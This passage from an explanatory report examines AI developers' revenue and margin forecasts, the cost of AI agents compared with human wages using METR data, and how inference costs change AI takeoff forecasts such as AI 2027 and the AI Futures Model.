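### The record in 2025 and 2026

Forecasts of both revenue and margins have missed by wide amounts, in both directions.

| Forecast | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gross margin, 2025 | 46% | 33% |
| Anthropic's gross margin, 2025 | 50% | about 40%, as estimated that December |
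| Anthropic's revenue, 2026 (2025 plan) | $15.2 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months |
| Anthropic's revenue, 2026 (raised forecast) | up to $18 billion | $33.2 billion in nine months |
| Anthropic's gross margin, 2028 | up to 77% | 85% reported for the first half of 2026 |
| Anthropic's margin after all compute, second quarter of 2026 (PitchBook) | 44% | 52% |
| OpenAI's results, late 2026 | internal projection | nearly 20% lower |

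Both developers overestimated their 2025 margins. According to The Information, rising server costs were the main pressure on OpenAI's forecasts. At its forecast margin of 46%, OpenAI would have spent about $7.1 billion on inference, $1.7 billion less than its actual margin of 33% implies.

The errors in 2026 were much larger and mostly in the other direction. At the start of the year, Anthropic raised its revenue forecast to as much as $18 billion for 2026 and $55 billion for 2027, The Information reported. If the fourth quarter matches October's pace of $80 billion a year, revenue for 2026 will be about $53 billion, close to the company's forecast for 2027. Anthropic had also just delayed the year it expected to stop using up cash from 2027 to 2028. Yet its operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, before spending on equipment, according to Sacra.

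The 85% margin came two years before the planned date for reaching 77%, and a forecast extrapolated from 2024's −94% would have been far too low. But the 85% and 77% figures may not measure the same thing. If more than about a fifth of Anthropic's other compute was serving customers, the true margin for the half-year was below 77%. Six months of high margins during a shortage are also too little evidence to refute skeptics such as DeLong, who doubt that the profits will last.

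PitchBook's measure avoids the accounting problem, but it shows that Anthropic's margin was very unstable. The margin rose from 29% in the first quarter, PitchBook's bear case, to 52% in the second, close to its bull case, then fell to 42% in the third, its base case. PitchBook had said that the third quarter, when Anthropic began paying SpaceX's full price, would show whether the improvement was lasting. Some of it was, since Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute that quarter, down from 71 cents in the first.

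Profit forecasts were hard to score because the result depended on which costs were counted. SemiAnalysis' forecast that Anthropic would make a profit of over $1 billion in the third quarter was right only if the donation-matching charge is excluded. Nolan reports that with stock-based compensation also excluded, the operating margin was 15%, or about $2.5 billion in operating profit.

OpenAI's record in 2026 is less favorable. Its third-quarter revenue rose nearly 50% to $10 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*, but its adjusted losses widened, according to the title of Dina (2026), *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue then stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September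 to the end of November. Revenue would have to grow about 55% a year for four years from that level to reach $284 billion.

Over periods this short, mistakes about demand mattered more than mistakes about cost. In 2025, Anthropic planned for $15.2 billion in revenue in 2026, which would have given $12 billion in gross profit at a 77% margin. Its 2026 revenue will probably be $53 billion, 3.5 times the plan. Even at a 45% margin, the lowest consistent with its accounts for the first half of the year, that would give $24 billion in gross profit.

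### How much each forecast changes

Replacing software-like margins with lower ones changes profits substantially, even if revenue stays the same.

| Forecast | With the higher margin | With the lower margin | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's gross profit on $70 billion in 2028 | $54 billion (77%) | $35 billion (50%) | −35% |
| OpenAI's gross profit on $284 billion in 2030 | $199 billion (70%) | $148 billion (52%) | −26% |
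| Revenue Anthropic needs to justify $965 billion | $345 billion to $450 billion | $480 billion to $675 billion | about +40% to +50% |

The last row assumes that a gross margin ten points lower reduces free cash flow from 30–35% of revenue to 20–25%. A margin ten points higher would cut the revenue needed by about a quarter. Anthropic now needs more revenue to justify its share price than it did in PitchBook's calculation. Sacra values the company at $1.5 trillion, which by the same method requires $415 billion to $525 billion of revenue in 2030, even if free cash flow is 40–45% of revenue.

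A developer can still meet its revenue forecast when serving costs are higher than expected, as long as it can get the extra compute. OpenAI's plan requires 1.6 times as much spending on inference at a 52% margin as at 70%. If its margin were 52% but it could get only the compute it would need at 70%, its 2030 revenue would be about $178 billion instead of $284 billion, or 37% less. It could make up some of the difference by serving customers with chips meant for training, which takes up about two-thirds of its compute budget, but that would slow work on the models that attract customers.

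The largest changes are in forecasts that depend on how buyers respond to price. In Morningstar's interview *How Anthropic makes money*, Rolfes argues that usage can grow faster than prices fall. He cites July figures from Vercel, which gives developers access to AI models. The average token price there fell 13.6%, while token use rose 59% and spending rose 37%. If the lower price caused all of the extra use, the price elasticity of demand was about 3. On the same assumption, November's figures for paid models gave an elasticity of only 1.2, or about 0.8 if some of the growth would have happened anyway.

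Halving the price of tokens quadruples spending on them if the elasticity is 3, but reduces it by 13% if the elasticity is 0.8. Better models and new customers probably explain most of Vercel's growth, so a forecaster who attributed all of it to price would greatly overestimate the revenue that further price cuts would add.

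## AI cost against human wages, and when deployment pays

An employer deciding whether to give a task to an AI agent can use the cost ratio, which is the agent's cost for the task divided by a person's. The agent is cheaper when the ratio is below 1. METR's time horizon, the length of task that agents complete half the time, has grown exponentially. Whether employers can afford to use agents on these longer tasks depends on how the cost ratio has changed.

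Longer tasks cost more whether a person or an AI does them, so a rising cost per task does not show whether AI is becoming more expensive relative to human wages. Suppose an engineer costs $120 an hour and an agent does a one-hour task for $4, or 3.3% of the engineer's wages. A newer agent can do four-hour tasks, which would cost $480 in wages.

| Agent's cost for a four-hour task | Cost per hour of human work | Cost ratio |
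|---|---|---|
| $4 | $1 | 0.8% |
| $16 | $4 | 3.3% |
| $160 | $40 | 33% |

Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, argues that only cases like the $160 one should count as progress from inference scaling. In the $16 case, the agent is doing a larger job at the same efficiency, and that trend could continue indefinitely. The agent's cost relative to the engineer's could not keep rising, because the agent would eventually cost more than the engineer.

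### Ord's reading of METR's chart

Ord, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), tried to measure how the hourly cost was changing. He could not use METR's total spending directly, because METR wants to find the best performance a model can reach and so lets agents run until their results stop improving, and sometimes far beyond that point. He instead used a chart from METR's page on GPT-5 that plots each model's time horizon at different levels of spending per task.

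Ord looked for two points on each model's curve. The "sweet spot" is where the model's hourly rate, meaning spending divided by time horizon, is lowest. The "saturation point" is where a 10% increase in spending lengthens the time horizon by only 1%. The following invented curve illustrates this.

| Spending limit per task | Time horizon | Cost per hour of human work |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 3 minutes | $2 |
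| $0.50 | 30 minutes | $1 |
| $2 | 60 minutes | $2 |
| $20 | 100 minutes | $12 |
| $100 | 115 minutes | $52 |

The sweet spot is at 30 minutes, where the agent costs $1 an hour. The saturation point is near $20, because spending five times as much adds only 15 minutes. Ord acknowledges that any definition of saturation is somewhat arbitrary.

These are Ord's readings from the real chart:

| | Best hourly rate | Hourly cost on harder tasks |
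|---|---|---|
| Human software engineer | $120 | roughly the same |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | $0.40 | not given |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 at the start of its plateau |
| GPT-5 | not given | $13 at 45 minutes, $120 at 2 hours |
| o3 | $40 | $350 at 1.5 hours |

At its full time horizon, o3 cost nearly three times as much as the engineer and still failed half the time. Retrying until it succeeded would cost an average of about $700 per hour of human work.

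Models with longer time horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, at both the sweet spot and the saturation point. Ord considered this moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially. If so, METR's trend would increasingly reflect what models can do regardless of cost, and practical use would fall further behind it.

The highest figures are the least reliable. METR estimated the costs of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, and Ord suspected that the true costs were several times lower. If o3 cost a third as much, its hourly cost would fall from $350 to $117, about the same as the engineer's. A similar METR chart that counts tokens instead of dollars shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's models and the others. Ord also had only a few models to compare and did not plot hourly cost against release date. Some models answered only when their budget had nearly run out,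 which distorts the ends of their curves.

### A cost ratio of about 3%

In 2026 a critic of Ord's method reanalyzed METR's data and reached the opposite conclusion. The critic estimated each run's cost from its token count and public prices, then divided it by METR's figure for the human cost of the same task. For each model, the critic calculated the median ratio across successful runs on tasks close to the model's 50% time horizon. This median was about 3% for leading models, or $3.60 for work that takes a $120-an-hour engineer one hour. It showed no upward trend as time horizons grew from minutes to hours.

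The critic then tested whether a tight budget would slow progress. The "affordable" time horizon is the longest task for which

chance of success × chance that a successful run is within budget ≥ 50%

If an agent completes 70% of tasks of a given length, and 80% of those successes are within budget, it completes 56% of the tasks within budget, which is above the 50% needed for that length to qualify. For longer tasks with a success rate of 55%, 91% of its successes would need to be within budget.

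The critic applied this to models released after 2024, with no spending limit and with limits of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32 of human cost. The strictest limit allows $30 for a task that takes the $120-an-hour engineer eight hours. The affordable time horizon doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months in every case. Some models could not meet the stricter limits, so those trends rest on fewer data points, but the limits seem to have had little effect on the rate of progress.

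### Why the estimates differ so much

According to the critic, Ord's method divides the cost of long tasks by the length of shorter ones. METR calculates a model's time horizon by fitting a curve to its results on tasks of many lengths. A success on an eight-hour task can therefore raise the time horizon even if it is only two hours. The spending limit has to be high enough to pay for the eight-hour task, but Ord divides it by two hours.

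Suppose an agent always costs $2 for each hour a human would need to do the task. Raising the spending limit from $2 to $8 lets it complete some four-hour tasks, which increases its fitted time horizon to 1.6 hours. Ord's method then gives an hourly cost of $8 ÷ 1.6 = $5, even though no task cost more than $2 an hour.

The critic found that GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours had a median cost of $1.29. Under Ord's method, GPT-5 needs a spending limit of more than $10 to reach a time horizon in that range. Above $10, most of the further improvement in its time horizon came from tasks of 4 to 16 hours. The critic estimated that Ord's method overstates the typical hourly cost by a factor of 9 to 64 across the models.

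Part of this gap probably comes from comparing a limit with a median. A spending limit has to cover unusually expensive runs, while the median is the cost of a typical successful run. A company that buys thousands of runs pays the mean for each, on average, and a few expensive runs can raise the mean well above the median. But in the critic's data the mean was also far below Ord's figures, so using it does not support the high estimates.

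Greenblatt had also objected that METR produced the low-budget part of each curve by cutting agents off early, so an agent that planned to finish its work at the end would get no credit for it. An agent that knew its budget from the start would probably do better. Ord accepted that the curves do not show the best each model could do for the money. He had noted earlier in the exchange that the hourly cost at the sweet spot and saturation point can rise even when a new model beats the old one at every budget.

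This can happen without making any buyer worse off:

| Spending limit | Old model's time horizon | New model's time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| $20 | 1 hour | 5 hours |

If both models level off at the longest time horizon in the table, the old one costs $2 an hour at its limit and the new one $4. But the new model does a two-hour task for $1 an hour, which is less than the old model's hourly cost on any task. The hourly cost at the limit can therefore rise from one model to the next without AI becoming less competitive with people on any particular task.

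The critic's method better estimates what a successful task costs, since it uses the cost of actual runs and more recent models. Ord's question is still worth asking about capabilities that a model has only just reached, where users may have to pay for very long runs or many attempts.

### How far to trust the 3%

The figure covers only successful runs, and agents may succeed mostly on tasks that happen to be cheap. A user also pays for failures. If *s* is the cost of a successful attempt and *f* the cost of a failed one, both as shares of the human cost, and a fraction *p* of attempts succeed, then

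cost ratio per success = s + f × (1 − p) ÷ p

With s = 3% and p = 50%, the ratio is 3% + f. If failures cost the same as successes, the ratio is 6%, and if they cost ten times as much, it is 33%. The agent loses its cost advantage once a failed attempt costs 97% of the human wage, or about 24% if the success rate is 20%.

When the critic included failed runs, the median ratio rose for OpenAI's early reasoning models, which had run up high costs on tasks they did not finish. It barely changed for most other models, and there was still no upward trend. Users can limit their losses by stopping an attempt once it has cost, say, 10% of what a person would charge.

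The prices are estimates too. METR's data give only the total number of tokens for most runs, so the critic assumed that half were input and half output. This could overstate the cost, because agents mostly read, and cached input is cheap. If a token count included everything the model re-read, the 50-step run that cost $1.93 in the earlier example would cost $27 by this method. An error that large is unlikely, because the critic checked the method against a few tasks with known costs and found it reasonably accurate. The public prices were also sometimes higher than the developer's own, and for Claude 3.5 Sonnet they were twice as high. Both errors would make the true ratio lower than 3%.

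The human times could be too long or too short. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that some are expert estimates or come from quality checks, because METR has no reliable measurements for those tasks. If people needed half the time listed, the cost ratio would double to 6%.

None of these errors seems large enough to explain the 33-fold gap between 3% and the cost of a person. The lack of a trend is less certain. Models ran with different supporting software, which can change how many tokens they use, and an error that varied between models could hide a moderate rise. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and developers may have trained their models on similar ones. The 3% is therefore strong evidence about costs on self-contained software tasks, but much weaker evidence about costs in ordinary office work.

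### The same agent at larger budgets

An agent can be much cheaper than a person for the first part of a job and much more expensive for the rest. METR (2026) measured this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is better value than the person only below that budget.

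METR first estimated what it costs for people to cut training time by 1%. Interviews with two frequent contributors suggested that this took about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR rounded this to $2,500, a figure it considers very uncertain. It then had agents start from a version of the program that people had already optimized heavily, with a training time of about 86 seconds.

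The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR retested them. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 improved the program by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, with budgets of up to $10,000. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. An agent that spent the full $10,000 on a 1.5% gain would have paid about $6,700 per percentage point, 2.7 times the human cost. People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the competition, so these gains were small.

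Running an agent twice does not double its gain, because agents seem able to find only certain kinds of improvement. Once they have found those, more money buys little. METR expects an agent to have a shorter expenditure horizon on a problem where other agents have already made the easy improvements.

Inference was a minor part of the cost. Each agent had constant access to four machines with H100 chips to run experiments, which made up about 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. If inference is 20% of the total, making tokens free lowers the cost by only 20%. METR thinks the agents ran more experiments than necessary, but it also thinks greater efficiency would not change the expenditure horizons dramatically.

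The models METR tested are now old, and they do not include Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 needs 26% fewer steps than Opus 4.8 for similar performance. The results also cover only one problem, and people and agents worked on it separately. A person who used an agent only for the improvements it can find cheaply might do better than either alone.

Cunningham (2026) writes in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can usually either do a task for less than a person or not do it at all. Relatively few tasks fall in between, where an agent could succeed but only at a higher cost. This helps explain why people still do so much work despite a 3% cost ratio.

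Spending on agents can therefore be a poor guide to their value. Cunningham shows that for a buyer who spends the best amount,

spending ÷ value = elasticity of value with respect to spending

Here an elasticity of 0.1 means that 10% more spending adds about 1% more value. At that elasticity, a company would spend $1 on agents for every $10 of value they produce. If human work had an elasticity of 0.5, the company would spend $5 on people for the same $10. An outsider looking only at its budget would conclude that people were producing five times as much value as agents.

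If AI costs 3% of the human wage for a task, companies could spend many times more on AI and still pay less than the wage. Whether the extra spending would help depends on the task. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher* suggests that extra tokens help most with large software projects that split into parts and with experiments that reward trying many cheap ideas, but it adds that METR does not yet know where the limits are.

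### The wait until use pays

Some capabilities will still be expensive when a model first demonstrates them. Suppose the AI's cost is R times the human cost at that point and then falls by a factor of D each year. After *t* years the cost ratio is R ÷ D^t. Setting this equal to 1 gives the wait until the AI is as cheap as a person:

years = ln R ÷ ln D

| Cost ratio at first demonstration | Wait if cost falls 5-fold a year | Wait if cost falls 10-fold a year |
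|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | none | none |
| 10 | 1.4 years | 1 year |
| 100 | 2.9 years | 2 years |

When the ratio of AI cost to human wages is 0.03, the formula gives a negative delay, so deployment pays as soon as an agent can do the task. Even at a ratio of 100, the delay is only two or three years.

Epoch AI gives an example in which the first AI that can perfectly replicate the web interface of a complex economic model does so for $50,000. If the cost falls tenfold a year, it is $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If a person would charge $500 for the job, the AI initially costs 100 times as much and matches the human price after ln(100) ÷ ln(10) = 2 years. If a person would charge $5,000, it does so after one year. At a fivefold yearly decline, the AI would still cost $2,000 after two years.

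For a new capability, the wait could be shorter than the table suggests. Roodman and Bye found that the quarterly decline slowed from 66% to 32% over two years. At those rates, a ratio of 10 would fall to 1 in about seven months, and a ratio of 100 in about 16 months. The wait could be longer for office and software tasks, which their benchmarks did not cover.

The formula also gives a sense of how much it would matter if Ord were right. Suppose the cost ratio at first demonstration is above 1 and triples each year. If costs fall tenfold a year, each new capability takes ln 3 ÷ ln 10 = 0.48 years longer to become affordable than one that appeared a year earlier, so capabilities that arrived a year apart would become affordable about a year and a half apart. Practical use would fall steadily behind what is possible, as Ord predicted, but it would advance at about two-thirds of the speed, or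 about 60% if costs fell fivefold a year.

### Checking, failures and integration

Even an agent that costs almost nothing can be a bad buy, because someone has to check its work and redo what it got wrong. Suppose a person checks each result and does the task from scratch when the agent has failed. If *a* is the agent's cost and *v* the cost of checking, both as shares of the human cost, and *p* is the success rate, using the agent pays when

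a + v < p

For a one-hour task at $120, with an agent that costs $3.60 and succeeds half the time, the costs are:

| | Agent | Checking | Redoing failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking takes 15 minutes | $3.60 | $30 | $60 | $93.60 |
| Same, with free tokens | $0 | $30 | $60 | $90 |
| Same, with a 75% success rate | $3.60 | $30 | $30 | $63.60 |
| Checking takes 30 minutes | $3.60 | $60 | $60 | $123.60 |

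The agent costs 3% of the wage, but using it saves only 22%. If checking takes half an hour, it saves nothing. Making tokens free would increase savings much less than raising the success rate. The table assumes the checker catches every mistake, so real savings would be lower wherever mistakes get through.

Including these costs changes the waiting time to

years = ln(R ÷ (p − v)) ÷ ln D

If AI succeeds half the time and checking its work costs 25% as much as having a human do the task, a capability with an initial AI-to-human cost ratio of 10 takes 1.6 to 2.3 years to become worthwhile, instead of 1 to 1.4. At that success rate, if checking costs at least 50% of the human cost, falling token prices alone can never make deployment worthwhile. The formula leaves out improvements in the success rate from better models, which would shorten the wait.

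Companies can avoid some failures by choosing whether a model or a person does each task. METR describes a measure in which each problem goes to whichever model or human expert can solve it most cheaply. Suppose an agent costs $10 per task on half the tasks and $500 per task on the rest, while a person costs $120 per task on all of them. Giving every task to the agent costs $255 per task on average. Giving the agent only the $10 tasks and a person the rest lowers the average to $65. A company can do this only if it can tell in advance which tasks the agent can do for $10.

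In *From Hype to ROI*, Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) applied a more detailed version of this calculation to security operations centers, where analysts investigate alerts about possible attacks. Their model includes salaries, inference, infrastructure, and the time analysts spend checking the AI's output and redoing work it got wrong. Many of these numbers are uncertain, so they ran simulations that drew each one at random from a plausible range.

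Most of the combinations tested lost money. The profitable ones combined highly accurate models, paid for by the token, with low setup costs and little uncertainty about how well the AI would work. Running a model on the center's own chips cost more than it saved, because a typical center has too few alerts to keep the chips busy.

The price of the model mattered less than whether it could work without supervision. In the low-uncertainty case, the most accurate models could justify setup costs of about 10% of the center's usual operating costs. Letting them work fully on their own raised this to 80–90%, while removing the cost of redoing mistakes raised it only to 20%. The simulations cover only one kind of workplace, so they cannot show how often AI loses money in general, but they do show that losses can be widespread even when token prices are low.

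Finished tasks also have to fit into a larger process. If a company's reviewers can approve only 10 code changes a week and its programmers already write that many, agents that write 30 will not increase the number it releases.

Coding is also only part of what a software product costs. Suppose a company spends $30,000 on coding and $70,000 on design, review, testing and sales. If agents do the coding at 3% of its former cost, the total falls from $100,000 to $70,900, or about 71% of the original.

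### Wages and speed

Wages vary much more between countries than token prices do. If an agent costs $3.60 for each hour of work it replaces, that is 3% of the wage of an engineer paid $120 an hour, 12% for one paid $30 and 36% for one paid $10. On tasks that agents can already do at this cost, all three employers would save money, before counting the costs of checking the work and of failures.

Wages matter more for a new, expensive capability. If it starts at ten times the cost of the $120 engineer, it starts at 40 times the cost of the $30 one, which adds 7 to 10 months to the wait for it to become cheaper than the engineer. Employers in high-wage countries would therefore tend to adopt such capabilities first. A company with offices in several countries might move the work to cheaper staff instead of waiting.

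Some buyers will pay more than the human cost to get work done sooner. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete successfully. Suppose a website failure costs a shop $1,000 an hour. If an engineer takes four hours to fix it, the shop pays $480 in wages and loses $4,000 in sales. An agent that fixes it in one hour for $600 has a cost ratio of 1.25 but saves the shop $2,880 overall.

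## How inference cost changes takeoff forecasts

Takeoff is the period in which AI speeds up its own development and its capabilities rise quickly. Many arguments for a fast takeoff treat AI like ordinary software, assuming that once a developer has one system that can do a skilled researcher's job, it can copy the system to get millions of researchers. But each copy needs chips to run on, so how much research the copies can do depends on the cost of inference.

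### How many copies can run

*Counting AGIs*, a 2024 essay, gives a typical version of the argument. Thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers produce today's AI progress. If a developer could run at least that many AI workers of human ability, progress should accelerate substantially, and each advance would make the workers better. The essay also gives reasons this might not happen, such as AI ability reaching a plateau near the human level.

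The number of copies comes from a division:

number of AI workers = compute available for inference ÷ compute per worker

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* applies this to OpenAI in the fall of 2025. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100 chips and used about 44% of them for inference. It also estimates that OpenAI produced about 19 trillion tokens a day, based on that capacity and ChatGPT's message counts. The number of digital workers this represents depends on what counts as a day's work.

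| Measure of a day's work | Tokens per worker per day | Number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| Human thinking speed, 380 words a minute for 8 hours | 240,000 | 80 million |
| Tokens GPT-5 needs for eight hours of METR's software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million |

Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Some earlier estimates instead divided a developer's compute by the estimated computing power of a human brain, which would give only about 100,000. These workers could do only the tasks that GPT-5 could already do.

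In this formula, inference cost is the compute each worker uses. If each task takes ten times as much compute, the number of workers falls from 7 million to 700,000, and at a hundred times it falls to 70,000. That is still more than the roughly 10,000 people Epoch AI estimates work at frontier labs, but running that many AI workers would take all of OpenAI's inference capacity. If OpenAI kept serving customers and gave its AI workers 5% of its total compute, it could run about 8,000 of them.

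### Ord's argument about inference scaling

In the essay *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Forethought, 2025), Ord considers what happens if AI reaches human ability mainly by using more inference on each task. The research organization GovAI published a revised version, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, that October (Ord, 2025).

Ord starts from reports that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, had brought only modest gains beyond GPT-4, perhaps because good data was running out. This is now the most outdated of Ord's premises. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a set of forecasts from that summer, mentions a rumored "pretraining overhang" that might bring unusually fast progress that year.

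The next premise is that inference can replace pretraining. Ord offers a rule of thumb in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

effective scale = pretraining + 0.7 × inference

A hundredfold increase in inference is worth about a 25-fold increase in pretraining compute, or 1.4 orders of magnitude. This is close to the exchange rate in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's estimate. The exchange rate holds only until more inference stops improving the results, and Ord expects extra inference to work best on tasks with answers that someone can check.

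Ord then considers how many copies of a model a developer could run on the chips used to train it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated that there could be "millions". If the model needs 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can complete only 1% as many tasks. The developer could run 1% as many copies at full speed, or all the copies at 1% of the speed. Amodei estimated that AI would work at 10 to 100 times human speed, so the slowed copies would work at 10% to 100% of human speed.

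The gap between this system and an equally capable pretrained model is smaller than the 1% figure suggests, because larger models also take more compute to run. Since the number of parameters grows roughly with the square root of training compute, a model with 25 times the pretraining would need about five times as much compute per token. On the same chips, the system that relies on inference could do about 5% as many tasks as the larger model. However, a lab that did 25 times as much training in the same period would need 25 times as many chips, and could run copies of the model on all of them afterward.

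If the first human-level systems cost much less than human workers, their owners can use the profits to buy chips, run more copies and earn more. But each tenfold increase in the inference a system uses could raise its cost up to tenfold. If the system costs more than a human worker, this loop does not start until costs fall.

METR's data suggest how far costs could rise before that happens. At a cost ratio of 3%, a tenfold increase would still leave AI at 30% of the human wage. A hundredfold increase would raise it to three times the wage, but if costs then fell 5- to 13-fold a year, AI would match the human wage in about five to eight months. Ord's argument therefore supports a short delay if human-level AI needs about 100 times today's inference per task, and little or no delay if it needs ten times. Even a short delay could be useful, because researchers could study the system and policymakers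 could see it before it had large effects.

Ord also draws conclusions for AI policy:

- **Stolen and open weights.** Someone who steals a model's weights avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for inference. Weights are therefore less useful to anyone who wants to run a model at scale. But the GovAI version adds that a person who needs only a few answers, for example about a biological weapon, could pay for a lot of inference on each one.
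- **Training thresholds.** The EU's AI Act applies extra rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. By Ord's rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and given 10,000 times as much inference could perform like one trained with nearly 10²⁷.
- **Data centers.** Developers can spread inference across many sites more easily than training, which makes it harder for governments to track AI by watching the largest data centers.

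The February essay describes inference scaling as "breaking" the strategy of regulating by training compute. The GovAI version is more cautious, because the most capable systems will probably still use a lot of training compute. It suggests that regulators also test what models can do with large inference budgets.

### Inference as part of training

A developer can also use extra inference during training, so that users do not have to pay for it on every task. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program from DeepMind that learned the board game Go by repeating two steps:

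1. Amplification: the program played 25,000 games against itself, calling its neural network thousands of times to search through possible moves. This made it much stronger than the network alone.
2. Distillation: training adjusted the network to predict the results of that search, so that it played better without searching.

After 40 days and 29 million games, the program was rated 5,185 with search, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. Without search, it was rated 3,055, about the level of a professional. Distillation had thus moved a large amount of computation from play to training, though it recovered only part of the benefit of search.

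If the same process worked for language models, the software intuition would be much closer to the truth, because the developer would pay for the long reasoning once and each copy would be cheap to run. Ord thinks this could considerably shorten the time to human-level AI. But he is unsure it would work, because progress might level off quickly or each round might need a larger model. The GovAI version adds that labs had not visibly succeeded with it on language models by October 2025.

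### Running costs in takeoff models

Forecasters who build takeoff models mostly do include inference, but often in the definition of a milestone, where a reader can easily miss it.

Tom Davidson's compute-centric model from 2023 influenced several later ones. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Davidson used the human brain to estimate the training compute that human-level AI would require. The model divided AI research into many tasks and estimated how much more effective compute (compute multiplied by software efficiency) it would take to go from automating 20% of them to automating all of them. Its inputs included compute for running AI workers and compute for experiments. With Davidson's original settings, the model predicted human-level AI in 2040. With newer data, it gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

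*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, divides compute between training and inference. More of both lets AI do more kinds of tasks, and inference compute also determines how many "digital workers" do each task. An imaginary planner chooses how much to invest in chips, research and other capital to maximize the long-run value of consumption. If every task needed ten times as much compute to run, the same chips would supply a tenth as many digital workers. The planner could move compute from training to inference or build more chips, so output would fall by less than 90%.

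In the *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, AI reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. In a supplement, *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) calculates how many copies of a model a lab could run on a hypothetical inference chip. A thousand of these chips could run 440,000 copies of a model with 10 trillion parameters at 45 tokens per second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 tokens per second each. In the second arrangement, each copy is 30 times as fast, but the total output is about a fifteenth as large. Dean expects a leading lab to choose something in between, with about 300,000 copies at around 20 times human thinking speed.

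*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), another supplement, defines a "superhuman coder" partly by its cost. A company must be able to use 5% of its compute to run 30 agents for every human researcher, and each agent must complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best coder. A company with 1,000 researchers would need 30,000 agents. Dean's 300,000 copies are ten times as many, so there would still be enough agents if the model cost ten times as much to run, but not if it cost 100 times as much.

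The **AI Futures Model**, from the same group, replaced the AI 2027 forecasts in December 2025. Its main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a lab's entire coding staff using 5% of the lab's compute, so an AI that could do all the coding but needed half of the compute would not qualify.

A summary in the comments on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* gives the equations. For each coding task,

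coding labor = human labor + η × compute for running AI

where η is the amount of labor that a unit of compute provides, so a tenfold increase in inference cost divides η by ten. The model then takes roughly the square root of total coding labor, because many coders working in parallel get in each other's way, and combines the result with experiment compute.

If AI does nearly all the coding, dividing η by ten reduces coding labor tenfold and its square root by a factor of 3.2. The lab would then complete about 45% less experimental work if labor and experiment compute have equal weights, or about 22% less if labor has a weight of 20%. A tenfold increase in inference cost therefore slows research by much less than a factor of ten.

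Inference cost also delays the milestone itself. Suppose the cost of a capability falls 5- to 13-fold a year and a leading lab's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, as Dean projected. An AI that needs 50% of the lab's compute would need 5% after about seven to ten months. The true delay might be slightly longer, because both trends include better chips and this estimate counts them twice.

The forecasters have since added other ways to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. One uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a lab's programmers. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2, that uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. This is close to the mid-2028 median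 Kokotajlo gave earlier that year in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Inference cost affects this estimate only indirectly, since programmers' uplift depends on how much AI their employer is willing to pay for.

Another method extrapolates from a developer's revenue, but *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that this method leaves out changes in inference margins and in the share of compute used for inference. If a lab's revenue grew because it moved chips from research to serving customers, a forecaster using this method could mistake the growth for a sign of better AI.

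Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, models a takeoff that starts with cheap AI labor. It begins once AI can replace every researcher with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking at 30 times human speed. It holds compute constant, and AI labor grows in proportion to software quality. If the systems cost ten times as much to run, the lab would start with three for each researcher, and software would have to become ten times better to make up the difference.

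METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes the supply of AI labor is not a bottleneck, so inference cost does not affect its result.

| Model | Where inference cost enters | Direct effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's worker count | Compute per worker | 700,000 workers instead of 7 million |
| *GATE* | Compute needed to run each task | A tenth as many digital workers, before compute moves between uses |
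| AI 2027 | Copies and speed | 30,000 copies instead of 300,000, or a tenth of the speed |
| AI Futures Model | Labor per unit of compute, and the 5% limit | About 22% to 45% less experimental work, and a later milestone |
| Davidson and Houlden | Number and speed of systems at the start | 3 systems per researcher instead of 30 |
| METR's simple model | Nowhere | None |

The last column follows from each model's definitions and equations with everything else held constant. A full simulation would also include the effect of slower research on later research, which would make the differences grow over time.

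### Competition for a lab's chips

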